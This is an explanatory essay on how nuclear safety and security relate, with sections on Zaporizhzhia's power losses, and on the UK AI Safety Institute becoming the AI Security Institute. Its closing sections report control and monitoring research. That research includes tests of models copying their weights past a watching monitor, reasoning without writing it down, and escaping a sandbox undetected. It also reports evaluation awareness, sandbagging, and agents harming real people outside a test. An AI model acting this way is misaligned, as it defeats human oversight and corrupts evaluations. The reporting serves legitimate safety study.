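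### Sharing safety lessons and withholding security details

If a valve sticks at one plant, the same model may stick at others, and operators who hear about it can replace theirs before they fail. Publishing the fault does not make the valves more likely to stick. The Convention on Nuclear Safety therefore requires states to ensure that licence holders report significant incidents promptly to the regulator, and that important operating experience reaches other operators, regulators and international bodies.

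A description of a gap in a fence could help someone get through it, so security staff work on a "need to know" basis, which gives people only the information their authorised work requires. They also worry that news of one attack will inspire another. INSAG-24 counts keeping information from a potential attacker as part of the first line of defence. Secrecy is therefore itself a protective measure, although it also suits the many security staff who have military or police backgrounds.

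Some information does not fit this division. A detailed probabilistic safety assessment can show which combination of failures would do the most damage, and a saboteur could use that information. INSAG recommends withholding such detail and controlling reports of any safety event that exposes a security weakness. It also thinks managers may need to disclose some general information about security to keep the public adequately informed.

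The safety convention allows some secrecy, and the amended physical protection convention requires some disclosure. Under the safety convention, debates at review meetings are confidential, and states may withhold details of physical protection. Under the amended physical protection convention, a state must take steps to tell other affected countries about a theft of nuclear material, and to warn a country if it learns of a credible threat to sabotage a plant there. In both fields the rule is to tell the people who can use the information to prevent harm, who are nearly all operators of similar plants in the case of safety and usually a small group in the case of security.

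Because of this secrecy, however, operators learn less from security failures elsewhere than from accidents. Outsiders also have little way to tell whether a report is classified to protect the plant or the managers who neglected it.

### Containment and emergency access

The containment structure around a reactor, a thick shell of steel and reinforced concrete, serves both safety and security. It keeps radioactive material from escaping into the environment in an accident, and it shields the reactor from people outside in an attack. These purposes don't conflict, although security specialists may want the shell to withstand an impact that designers would not plan for if accidents were the only concern.

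Access is harder to arrange because the barriers that a plant puts around vital equipment to delay attackers until the police arrive also delay firefighters. A one-way door, like the office exits described earlier, lets workers out in an emergency but does not let firefighters in, because they approach from the same side as attackers. The door also weakens security if an employee is willing to open it for someone outside.

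Suppose a fire starts in a room containing safety equipment that keeps the reactor cool. Firefighters from the nearest town reach a locked barrier. The guards know that an attacker could have started the fire as a diversion, or could be wearing a firefighter's uniform. The fire may destroy the equipment while they check everyone carefully, but if they open the barrier without checking, they may let in a saboteur.

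INSAG-24 recommends resolving as much of this conflict as possible before a fire occurs. Safety and security specialists should examine the design together and look for a solution specific to the conflict. At this plant, they might screen the town's firefighters in advance and give the guards a quick way to recognise them. Joint exercises then test whether the plan works. If the conflict remains, the specialists should consider both safety and security and choose the arrangement that minimises the overall risk to the public.

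Minimising the overall risk is a sound aim, but the specialists would have to weigh the chance that a delay makes a fire worse against the chance that a quick entry helps an attacker, and they usually have an estimate only for the first. They must rely on judgement, so it matters a good deal who makes the final decision. INSAG's experts want a single chain of management at each plant to be responsible for both safety and security. A manager responsible only for security would have a strong incentive to keep the barrier shut.

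Armed police or soldiers who come to the plant may bar staff from rooms with equipment they need to operate, or take up firing positions that put safety equipment in the line of fire. INSAG-24 recommends that outside forces consult the operator before acting on the site. The operator and the state should identify in advance any situations in which those forces could not wait, and agree on a procedure for them.

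### The seven pillars and Zaporizhzhia

All these arrangements assume a government that controls its territory and can send help. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, one of Europe's largest, has been in Russian hands since March 2022 and stands on the front line. In the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, set out seven conditions, or "pillars", that he regarded as indispensable at any nuclear site in a war:

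1. Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores must remain physically intact.
2. All safety and security systems must work at all times.
3. Staff must be able to carry out their safety and security duties and make decisions free of undue pressure.
4. The site must have a secure supply of power from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport must reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency preparedness must be effective, both on the site and around it.
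7. The site must have reliable communications with the regulator and others.

The pillars describe what a plant needs, regardless of what threatens it. A missile, a storm or a supplier's bankruptcy could each cause a violation of the condition on supplies, and inspectors can report the violation without establishing who caused it or why.

The condition on power has failed most visibly. All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia are in cold shutdown and produce no electricity, but the plant still needs electricity to cool the fuel. According to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026), the main line has been out of service since 24 March 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reported that by 1 September the plant had been running on emergency diesel generators for more than 11 days. On 25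 November the plant lost outside power for the 28th time in the war when its last remaining line failed, reportedly because of military activity.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four of the Zaporizhzhia plant's 19 diesel generators then started automatically. Staff later shut down two of them to save fuel, turned off the site's heating and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. They kept cooling pumps running only for the spent fuel pools at two units. Temperatures stayed within normal limits but were rising, so staff would have to restart pumps periodically. The plant had enough diesel for more than ten days.

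The plant's 19 generators protect it well if one fails to start, but much less if fuel cannot reach the site. On 1 December the plant reported receiving 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). On 5 December a ninth local ceasefire, brokered by the IAEA, took effect, and crews completed the repairs needed to restore outside power. Grossi said the episode showed "how fragile nuclear safety and security remain" while the conflict threatened the plant's power supply.

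Loss of power is a standard subject of safety analysis, and INSAG-24 lists it among the unintended events that engineers must plan for. If a storm had brought down the line, nobody would have called it a security event. The generators would still have started and the fuel would have needed the same cooling. Only the repair would have been different, and much simpler, because the crews would not have needed a ceasefire between two armies.

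Attacks on people and emergency services were also security events that affected safety. In June 2026 drones damaged a fire station and several of its vehicles in the nearby city of Enerhodar, according to Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026). The station backs up the plant's own fire brigade, so although no radiation escaped, a later accident at the plant would have been harder to contain. Two weeks later Russia told the IAEA that a drone had killed the plant's chief engineer. Grossi condemned the reported strike as a serious threat to nuclear safety, according to Xinhua's *IAEA condemns reported drone strike killing ZNPP chief engineer* (2026).

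Describing a killing as a safety matter fits the glossary, in which safety covers radiation risks from any cause. It also lets the IAEA, which has to work with both governments, report damage to a plant's safety without deciding who is guilty. That would be much harder in a report on a crime. Each side routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026). When drones killed another plant worker in November, Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, blamed Ukraine, while the IAEA named no attacker (Katola, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026).

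The law on physical protection is of little help in this war. The amended convention does not apply to the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict where international humanitarian law already governs them. It also relies on a state to assess the threat and send reinforcements. At Zaporizhzhia, one state's army holds a plant on another state's territory, and both states' armies are part of the danger. No operator could reasonably prepare for that as a design basis threat.

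### Separate or joined?

The best argument for keeping safety and security apart is that they need different rules for sharing information. A single office that followed security rules for both might classify a report on a faulty valve that other plants urgently needed, while one that followed safety rules might circulate a map of a plant's weak points. Separate treaties probably make it easier for governments to be candid, because a government can let its neighbours question it about its reactors without discussing its guards. The two fields also require different skills, and an expert on metal fatigue may know nothing about armed intruders.

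Supporters of combining safety and security argue that both protect the same people, often with the same equipment, and that an attacker can cause an accident by disabling safety systems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls for a combined approach named "nuclear safety-security". One of its proposals is to make emergency electricity supplies more secure, and events at Zaporizhzhia have since provided a strong reason to do so. Separate offices can also undo each other's work, for example when one adds a barrier without checking who might need to get through it in a fire.

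INSAG-24 says that many countries see advantages in a single regulator for safety and security, but it does not compare the records of countries with and without one. It accepts separate regulators if they have a way to consult each other. The report was mainly the work of safety experts. AdSec's security advisers helped, but it does not necessarily represent their views.

The IAEA has since brought the two fields closer together. It used to publish separate reports on safety and security, as World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* notes, but in 2023 it published a joint report by the two advisory groups (IAEA, 2023). A year later, it published *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024), which collects guidance and national practices for regulators.

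The arguments for combining safety and security and for separating them are compatible if they apply to different things. Decisions about a plant are better combined, because whoever orders a security barrier should also be responsible if it hinders the response to a fire. Information is better kept under two sets of rules, because publicizing an attack may help it spread, which is not true of a fault. INSAG recommends roughly this combination, with one management chain at each plant, openness about most safety matters and confidentiality about most security matters. Someone must still decide which rule applies to a document that concerns both, and a manager who wants to hide something will usually prefer to classify it as a security matter.

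## The UK's change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government kept a single institute but changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It did not divide safety from security, as the nuclear conventions do, or join them under a new word such as surety. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. He and his department explained it in several texts over the next ten days. Anyone who read only the press release could easily have concluded that the institute would study people who misuse AI but not AI systems that escape human control.

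### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit in Paris ended three days before Kyle's announcement. It was part of a series that Britain had started with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the US vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the company. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict free speech. Near the end, he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window".

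Vance was much friendlier to security, promising in the same speech to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. A foreign official could reasonably have concluded that Washington would be more receptive to work on the dangers of AI if it was presented as security work. Richards (2025), who works on technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech for moving away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

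Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Britain and the United States did not, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Five months later, government minister Twycross (2025) gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons in almost the same words. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

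### The press release, the speech and the letter

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* both came out on 14 February. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee.

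| | Press release | Speech | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, with a note of who handles them |
| Risks from the models themselves | Absent | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Absent | Included, as "catastrophic" | Absent as a term |
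| Which models the institute will test | Absent | Open and closed models from any country | Open and closed models from any country |
| Who will see the test results | Absent | Allies but not the public | Absent |

Every danger the press release names involves a person using AI to do harm. Kyle, for example, promises to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The list of dangers begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and the release also describes the institute's subject more generally as the most serious risks posed by the technology. The release doesn't rule out work on loss of control, but only readers who already knew about that work would see that it could be included.

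In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that new risks would come from systems acting as agents with little human instruction. He cited a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

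The letter repeats the warning from Bengio's report almost word for word, but leaves out the sentence about catastrophe. It adds that the country must not ignore such risks. Onwurah's committee published the letter on 12 March (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Kyle had already given MPs the same warning on 24 February in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

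Loss of control fits under "security" in the speech because Kyle used the word in an unusual way. He said he was talking about risks to the British people, their way of life, and the country's sovereignty and stability. This defines security by what is at stake, whether or not anyone intended the harm, much as the IAEA defines safety. Kyle's usage also differs from the older meaning of "AI security", the protection of AI systems from attackers. The press release describes another body, the National Cyber Security Centre, as the national authority on cybersecurity, "including AI".

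### What readers of the press release missed

The release could mislead readers about the scope of the institute's work, and two early articles understandably got it wrong. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, a trade magazine article whose quotations from Kyle all come from the release, reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech, and turn to cybersecurity and crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats.

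In 2025, a researcher studying how to stop AI systems from evading their supervisors might have read only the release, concluded that the institute had lost interest in the subject, and applied for a job or grant elsewhere. The speech would have corrected that impression.

The release also omitted Kyle's remarks about testing. He told the conference that attackers could get around the safeguards (in the AI sense) of every model the institute had tested. He said the institute would test models from any country, including open models, but that the government could not discuss those results publicly and would share them with allies. He assured companies that the tests were not a barrier to selling their products.

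More than a year later, the OECD's policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) made the opposite mistake. It attributes the new name to "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks", and gives the wrong month for the change. The entry describes the institute's subjects better than the two magazines did, but it describes the announcement poorly, since the institute had covered both kinds of risk from the beginning and the only change of scope that ministers announced was the exclusion of bias and free speech.

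### Whether the work changed

In the press release, Kyle says that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, says that its focus "from the start has been on security". The release also announces a new team, a new partnership and a list of things the institute will not do, so both claims need checking against each of these.

The new criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the institute's remit already included crime and security before the team was created, along with the wider effects of AI on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures.

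The partnership was with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. The release describes the subject broadly as the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In the speech and the letter, Kyle said more specifically that the scientists would assess "dual-use" capabilities, those with both peaceful and military applications. In the speech he described the collaboration as something still to come, but in the letter, written ten days later, he said the two teams were already working closely together. Either they started very quickly or the collaboration already existed when it was announced.

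In an interview accompanying a report by Brooksl for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle said that the institute was "now starting" to test models from around the world, beyond those made in Europe and America.

The exclusion of bias is the hardest part to reconcile with "won't change". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had said that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, and its first list of evaluations included biased outputs. Kyle's texts also describe the exclusion in different ways. The press release, which says the institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech, reads as the announcement of a change. His speech and his statement to Parliament read as descriptions of how things already stood. In the speech, he said that the scientists "are not looking into" freedom of speech and are not deciding what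 counts as bias. The statement to Parliament is milder, because work that "doesn't centre on" these subjects might still touch them.

How much the institute gave up depends on how much work on bias it had been doing. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, said the institute had always concentrated mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. This is useful support for Hogarth because Bhatti was criticising the decision and had no reason to help the government defend it. Hogarth's claim is therefore plausible as a description of the institute's priorities, but it does not describe the 2023 remit, which also covered accidental and social harms, unless "security" means any serious risk to the public.

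So Kyle's promise holds for the research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. He did not propose to stop any of it, and in October 2025 a minister still listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). However, the institute's official scope became narrower, contrary to his promise.

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Kyle gave two reasons for the new name. The first, which he gave in Munich, was that it brought the government into line with what most people thought such an institute should be doing. The second was that it was more accurate. He told Parliament that the name better reflected the team's "essential remit", and he told the ITN interviewer that he wanted to be honest with the public about the work the institute was actually doing. The second reason implies that the old name had been misleading.

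A year later another minister gave a somewhat different explanation. In *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing, Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, why the name had changed. Narayan warned that his information was second-hand, since the decision came before his time. He said AI increasingly had implications for national security, and the government wanted the institute to keep these in mind as it focused more on them. He was also sure the name had helped to attract particular kinds of talent.

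Kyle said the new name better described work that had always been the same, whereas Narayan thought the work had been moving towards national security. Kyle made the decision, so his account is better evidence of the official reason. But Narayan's may well be true too. Kyle himself reported a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and it would be odd if that had not affected the institute's work.

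Many commentators suspected that the government also wanted to please the Trump administration, a third reason that no minister gave. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) discusses the renaming alongside the refusal to sign in Paris and the delay of a promised law requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing. The evidence for this motive is stronger for the delay than for the renaming. Anonymous sources in the governing Labour Party had told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please Washington, and Onwurah's committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation explained the delay. Jackson cites nobody in government who said the renaming was meant to please Washington.

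The official denial does not settle the matter either. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) quotes a Downing Street spokesman as saying "This isn't about the US," but he was talking about the Paris declaration, three days before the renaming.

The timing is weak evidence of American influence. A new team with the Home Office and a partnership with defence scientists probably took more than three days to arrange, so the plan is likely to be older than Vance's speech. American influence would still be possible, because others in Vance's administration had objected to regulation before he did. The content of the announcement is mixed evidence. Kyle singled out bias and freedom of speech, the two subjects on which Vance had attacked AI developers. But Kyle also warned of catastrophe if people lost control of AI, which he had no need to do if he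 only wanted to please Vance.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, suggests that Britain may have refused to sign the Paris declaration to defend what it had begun at Bletchley, since the government had complained that the declaration did too little about national security. Ministers may have wanted both to defend that work and to avoid conflict with an American government that disliked the word "safety". Calling the work "security" could protect an institute they valued, but none of them has said that this was the plan.

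### Where the work on bias went

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected most strongly to the exclusion of bias. Birtwistle, quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, welcomed fast action on crime but said he was "deeply concerned" that the AI Security Institute's new scope explicitly excluded any attention to bias. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle was about to cite as a warning about autonomous systems, also treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms of AI. He said it was unclear whether the government still planned to address them anywhere.

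Kyle said in his letter, and in his statement to Parliament ten days later, that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination. The assurance work, done in a different part of the department from the institute, is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI "safely and responsibly".

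This answer shows that the government had not abandoned the subject, but neither programme, as Kyle described it, tests the most advanced models before their release, which the institute does. If a leading model treated applicants from one ethnic group worse than others, the fault could spread to every recruitment product built on it. The challenge might fund a remedy, and assurance might help a careful employer notice the problem, but neither would necessarily catch it before the model was released.

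At the hearing in 2026, Narayan relied more on existing law. He said that equality and data protection law applied to AI as to any other technology, and that organisations using AI remain accountable for discriminatory results. He also accepted that regulators mostly check compliance after a product is in use. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that three regulators had told the committee that none of them could approve or forbid a new AI product. Another member, Lord Murray, raised the case of an algorithm that the welfare department had used to look for benefit fraud. It had produced discriminatory outcomes, and the government learned of the problem because campaigning organisations challenged it. This is only one case, and Narayan could not say whether the algorithm was AI, but testing before release is meant to prevent such late discoveries.

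Kyle gave a better argument in Munich for keeping the institute away from bias. He said its staff were scientists and "not politicians", so they should not decide what counts as discrimination. People disagree politically about which differences in treatment are unfair, but measuring those differences is a more technical job, and the institute never had the power to rule on a system. It could have reported how a model treated various groups and left the judgement to ministers and courts, much as it reports on a model's knowledge of chemistry without deciding how much is too much.

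Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He told The Independent that if the government ignored which data companies use to train their models, it would leave those choices to the largest internet platforms. Kyle did not address training data in his letter.

Kyle said that the new name met public expectations, but Birtwistle said that the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Neither cited a survey. They may both be right, since someone can expect a body called a security institute to study weapons and still want the government to check AI for bias.

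### Malfunctions, trust and independence

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, worried more about AI systems that go wrong. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, argues that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator. It compares this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is sound. The dangers it says are neglected include AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and malfunctions in water supplies, electricity grids and financial markets.

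Kyle's speech covers the part about deception and resistance, since he expressly included risks from the models themselves. The part about ordinary malfunctions remains open. If an AI system misreads a sensor and shuts down a pumping station, it has not escaped anyone's control and no criminal is involved. Kyle mentioned the use of AI in critical infrastructure only as a reason to take seriously the risks of AI acting without human direction. In nuclear terms, he included AI systems that behave like disloyal insiders but said little about equipment failures such as a stuck valve.

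Bhatti complained that the government had not changed the institute enough. She wanted ministers to turn it into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect the best ways to use AI, because she thought France, China and the United States were now more interested in adoption than in risk. In its press release, the government reasoned that protection from serious risks gives the public confidence in AI and so encourages its use. Kyle told the Munich conference that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it. Bhatti could reply that secret tests of what AI models know about biological weapons do little to reassure a small business considering a chatbot.

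Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, expected the partnership with the defence laboratory to bring more attention to the military use of frontier AI (Khlaaf, 2025). She welcomed the possibility that the AI Security Institute would investigate the risks, such as attackers extracting sensitive training data from a model. But she feared that "under the banner of security" it would examine such systems superficially and pass them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

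The government had chosen nearly the opposite approach. Kyle described the institute's work as based on partnerships with the leading companies, which took part voluntarily. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on using AI in public services. A separate unit of the department had negotiated the agreement, so it did not make Anthropic a client of the institute that examines it. But the release also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on continuing to work closely with the institute, and an outsider would find it hard to see much separation between the institute and the company.

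Narayan came closest to replying in 2026, when he told the committee that no other government body in the world had such access to models before their release, and that he saw no reason to change the institute's design, for example by giving it a basis in law. The access is valuable because a fault is easier to fix before release. Khlaaf's objection still has force, because companies that grant access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and Kyle had said that the public would not see the results of the new tests on models from around the world. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how thorough the tests are, as with classified reports on a nuclear plant's guards.

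## What the UK institute has done under each name

The institute (abbreviated AISI under both names) keeps some test results private but publishes its research priorities, so readers can check Kyle's promise that the work would not change. Its original plans are in the founding document of November 2023. *Our Research Agenda* came out in May 2025, three months after the renaming, and was still AISI's latest agenda in mid-2026. The best guide to its work in late 2026 is its blog, where many posts are labelled with a team or subject.

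| Area | Plans of November 2023 | Since the renaming | Change | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Tests of how far AI helps attackers | Still a priority, with two new biology studies in October 2026 | Kept | UK government, AISI's agenda, AISI's blog |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of how far AI helps cybercriminals | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025, then longer simulated attacks | Kept | UK government, AISI's agenda, AISI's blog |
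| Other crime | No separate area | A separate area, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Added | UK government, AISI's agenda, AISI's blog |
| Safeguards (in the AI sense) | Attacks on them to find weaknesses | The same | Kept | UK government, AISI's agenda |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception, self-copying and resistance to human intervention | The same, with new work on monitoring | Kept | UK government, AISI's agenda, AISI's blog |
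| Alignment | No separate area, only general research on safer systems | A separate area, with grants for outside researchers | Added | UK government, AISI's agenda, AISI's blog |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Tests of both | A separate area called "human influence" | Kept | UK government, AISI's agenda |
| Jobs, markets and infrastructure | Not among the planned tests | Part of a new area called "societal resilience" | Added | UK government, AISI's agenda |
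| Privacy | Tests of harm to privacy | A minor part of work on manipulation and AI agents | Reduced | UK government, AISI's agenda, AISI's blog |
| Bias and discrimination | Tests, and possible research on bias in training data | Absent from the agenda | Dropped | UK government, AISI's agenda |

The founding document described only what early evaluations would "likely" cover, so "dropped" means that a subject is missing from the later plans, not necessarily that the institute closed an existing team.

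### Money and staff

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had received an initial £100 million from the government. The founding document promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, but gave no annual figure. By mid-2026, AISI's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* put the institute's budget at £66 million a year. The two sums are not comparable, because the £100 million was not an annual budget and the taskforce also looked for new uses of AI in public services, a job that stayed with the department.

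HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, without specifying a period. The money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in a single year.

In a February 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute counted 23 technical researchers and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. It had more than 30 by May 2024. By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, though that category may also include engineers who do no research.

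The institute's interim director at that point, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the institute had kept Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who joined in early 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors, according to the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

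### Weapons, cyberattacks and crime

The institute's work on misuse, which fits the new name best, began under the old one. By May 2024 its researchers had tested leading models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and checked how well the models' safeguards worked.

For cyberattacks, the 2025 agenda describes two kinds of test. Automated tests quickly show what a model can do alone, but they often underestimate what a sophisticated attacker could get out of it, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model directly and assess how little human help it needs. In 2026 the institute reported results from longer simulated attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish. On a narrower set of cyber tasks, the length of task that leading models could finish alone was doubling every few months. The institute paused its riskiest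 cyber evaluations that summer after AI agents acted against real people outside a test. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The tests on other crime are simpler. Researchers and government partners wrote requests for technical help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and put them to various models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, insubstantial or substantial. These grades measure whether a model is willing to help, but not whether its help would work. Each test was also a single text request, whereas a determined criminal would rephrase the question and try again.

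The institute publishes much less about chemistry and biology. Its agenda lists "dual-use science" as a priority and defines it in one sentence, but deliberately omits the details. Its two biology studies of October 2026 are about protection as much as danger. One found that developers of openly available protein models can remove dangerous capabilities quite selectively by filtering the training data, although further training may restore them. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the original tools less effective.

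AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compiled two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It found that AI was rivalling or overtaking human experts in a growing number of fields. The report treats evaluations from November 2023 onwards as one series, with no break at the renaming, and describes the areas tested as critical to "national security and public safety".

### Loss of control and alignment

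The founding document treated loss of control as a safety problem, describing tests for it as a way to "avoid such accidents". The institute kept working on loss of control after the renaming, but in March 2025, a month later, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* grouped it with misuse under "security risks".

Some of the institute's methods come from nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, researchers start from a disaster, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nuclear engineers can often attach a failure rate to each branch, as with the two cooling pumps, but nobody has comparable data for an AI system that deceives its supervisors. The institute also uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method Nancy Leveson helped develop, to look for the kind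 of design faults she warned about.

Researchers then break a dangerous ability into smaller ones and test those. They built 50 tasks for self-copying. In one, a model doing a legitimate job must also send out a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy) without alerting another model that is monitoring it.

The agenda separates alignment from control, which is the study of whether monitoring and restrictions would stop a model that tried to do harm. The institute has sketched how a company might argue that it is safe to let an AI agent work on its internal systems. The argument is based on an exercise in which a red team plays the attacker and tries to leak data. It holds only if the red team has drawn out the model's full ability to leak data, the defences work as well in daily use as they did in the exercise, and the company estimates the remaining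 risk cautiously.

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Much of the institute's own alignment research is theoretical and has little to do with catching criminals. The alignment team studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge answers too complex to check directly. A dishonest system can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute, and the team is looking for conditions under which this tactic would fail. It also looks for mathematical guarantees that a system has a desired property, such as honesty, once its training has settled.

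The institute funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the project supports work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Applicants can study how to block dangerous actions that a system attempts, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. That is about 40% of the institute's annual budget, although the partners provide some of the money and the grants may run for several years. Even so, the institute would probably not have built a project of this size if it had given up on loss of control when it changed its name.

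### Models that are harder to monitor

No developer can yet guarantee alignment, so companies also use monitors to catch an AI agent before it does harm. A monitor is often another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and other evidence, and expected such oversight to erode unless somebody intervened.

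On 2 December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models were showing this erosion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical paper behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the changes were faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take the student six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning will miss anything a model works out without writing it down.

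Another test measured whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

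In a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that it behaved differently as a result, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test would then reveal little about its usual behaviour. The 2025 agenda had already included plans to test for a related problem, in which a model recognises an evaluation and deliberately does badly to hide what it can do.

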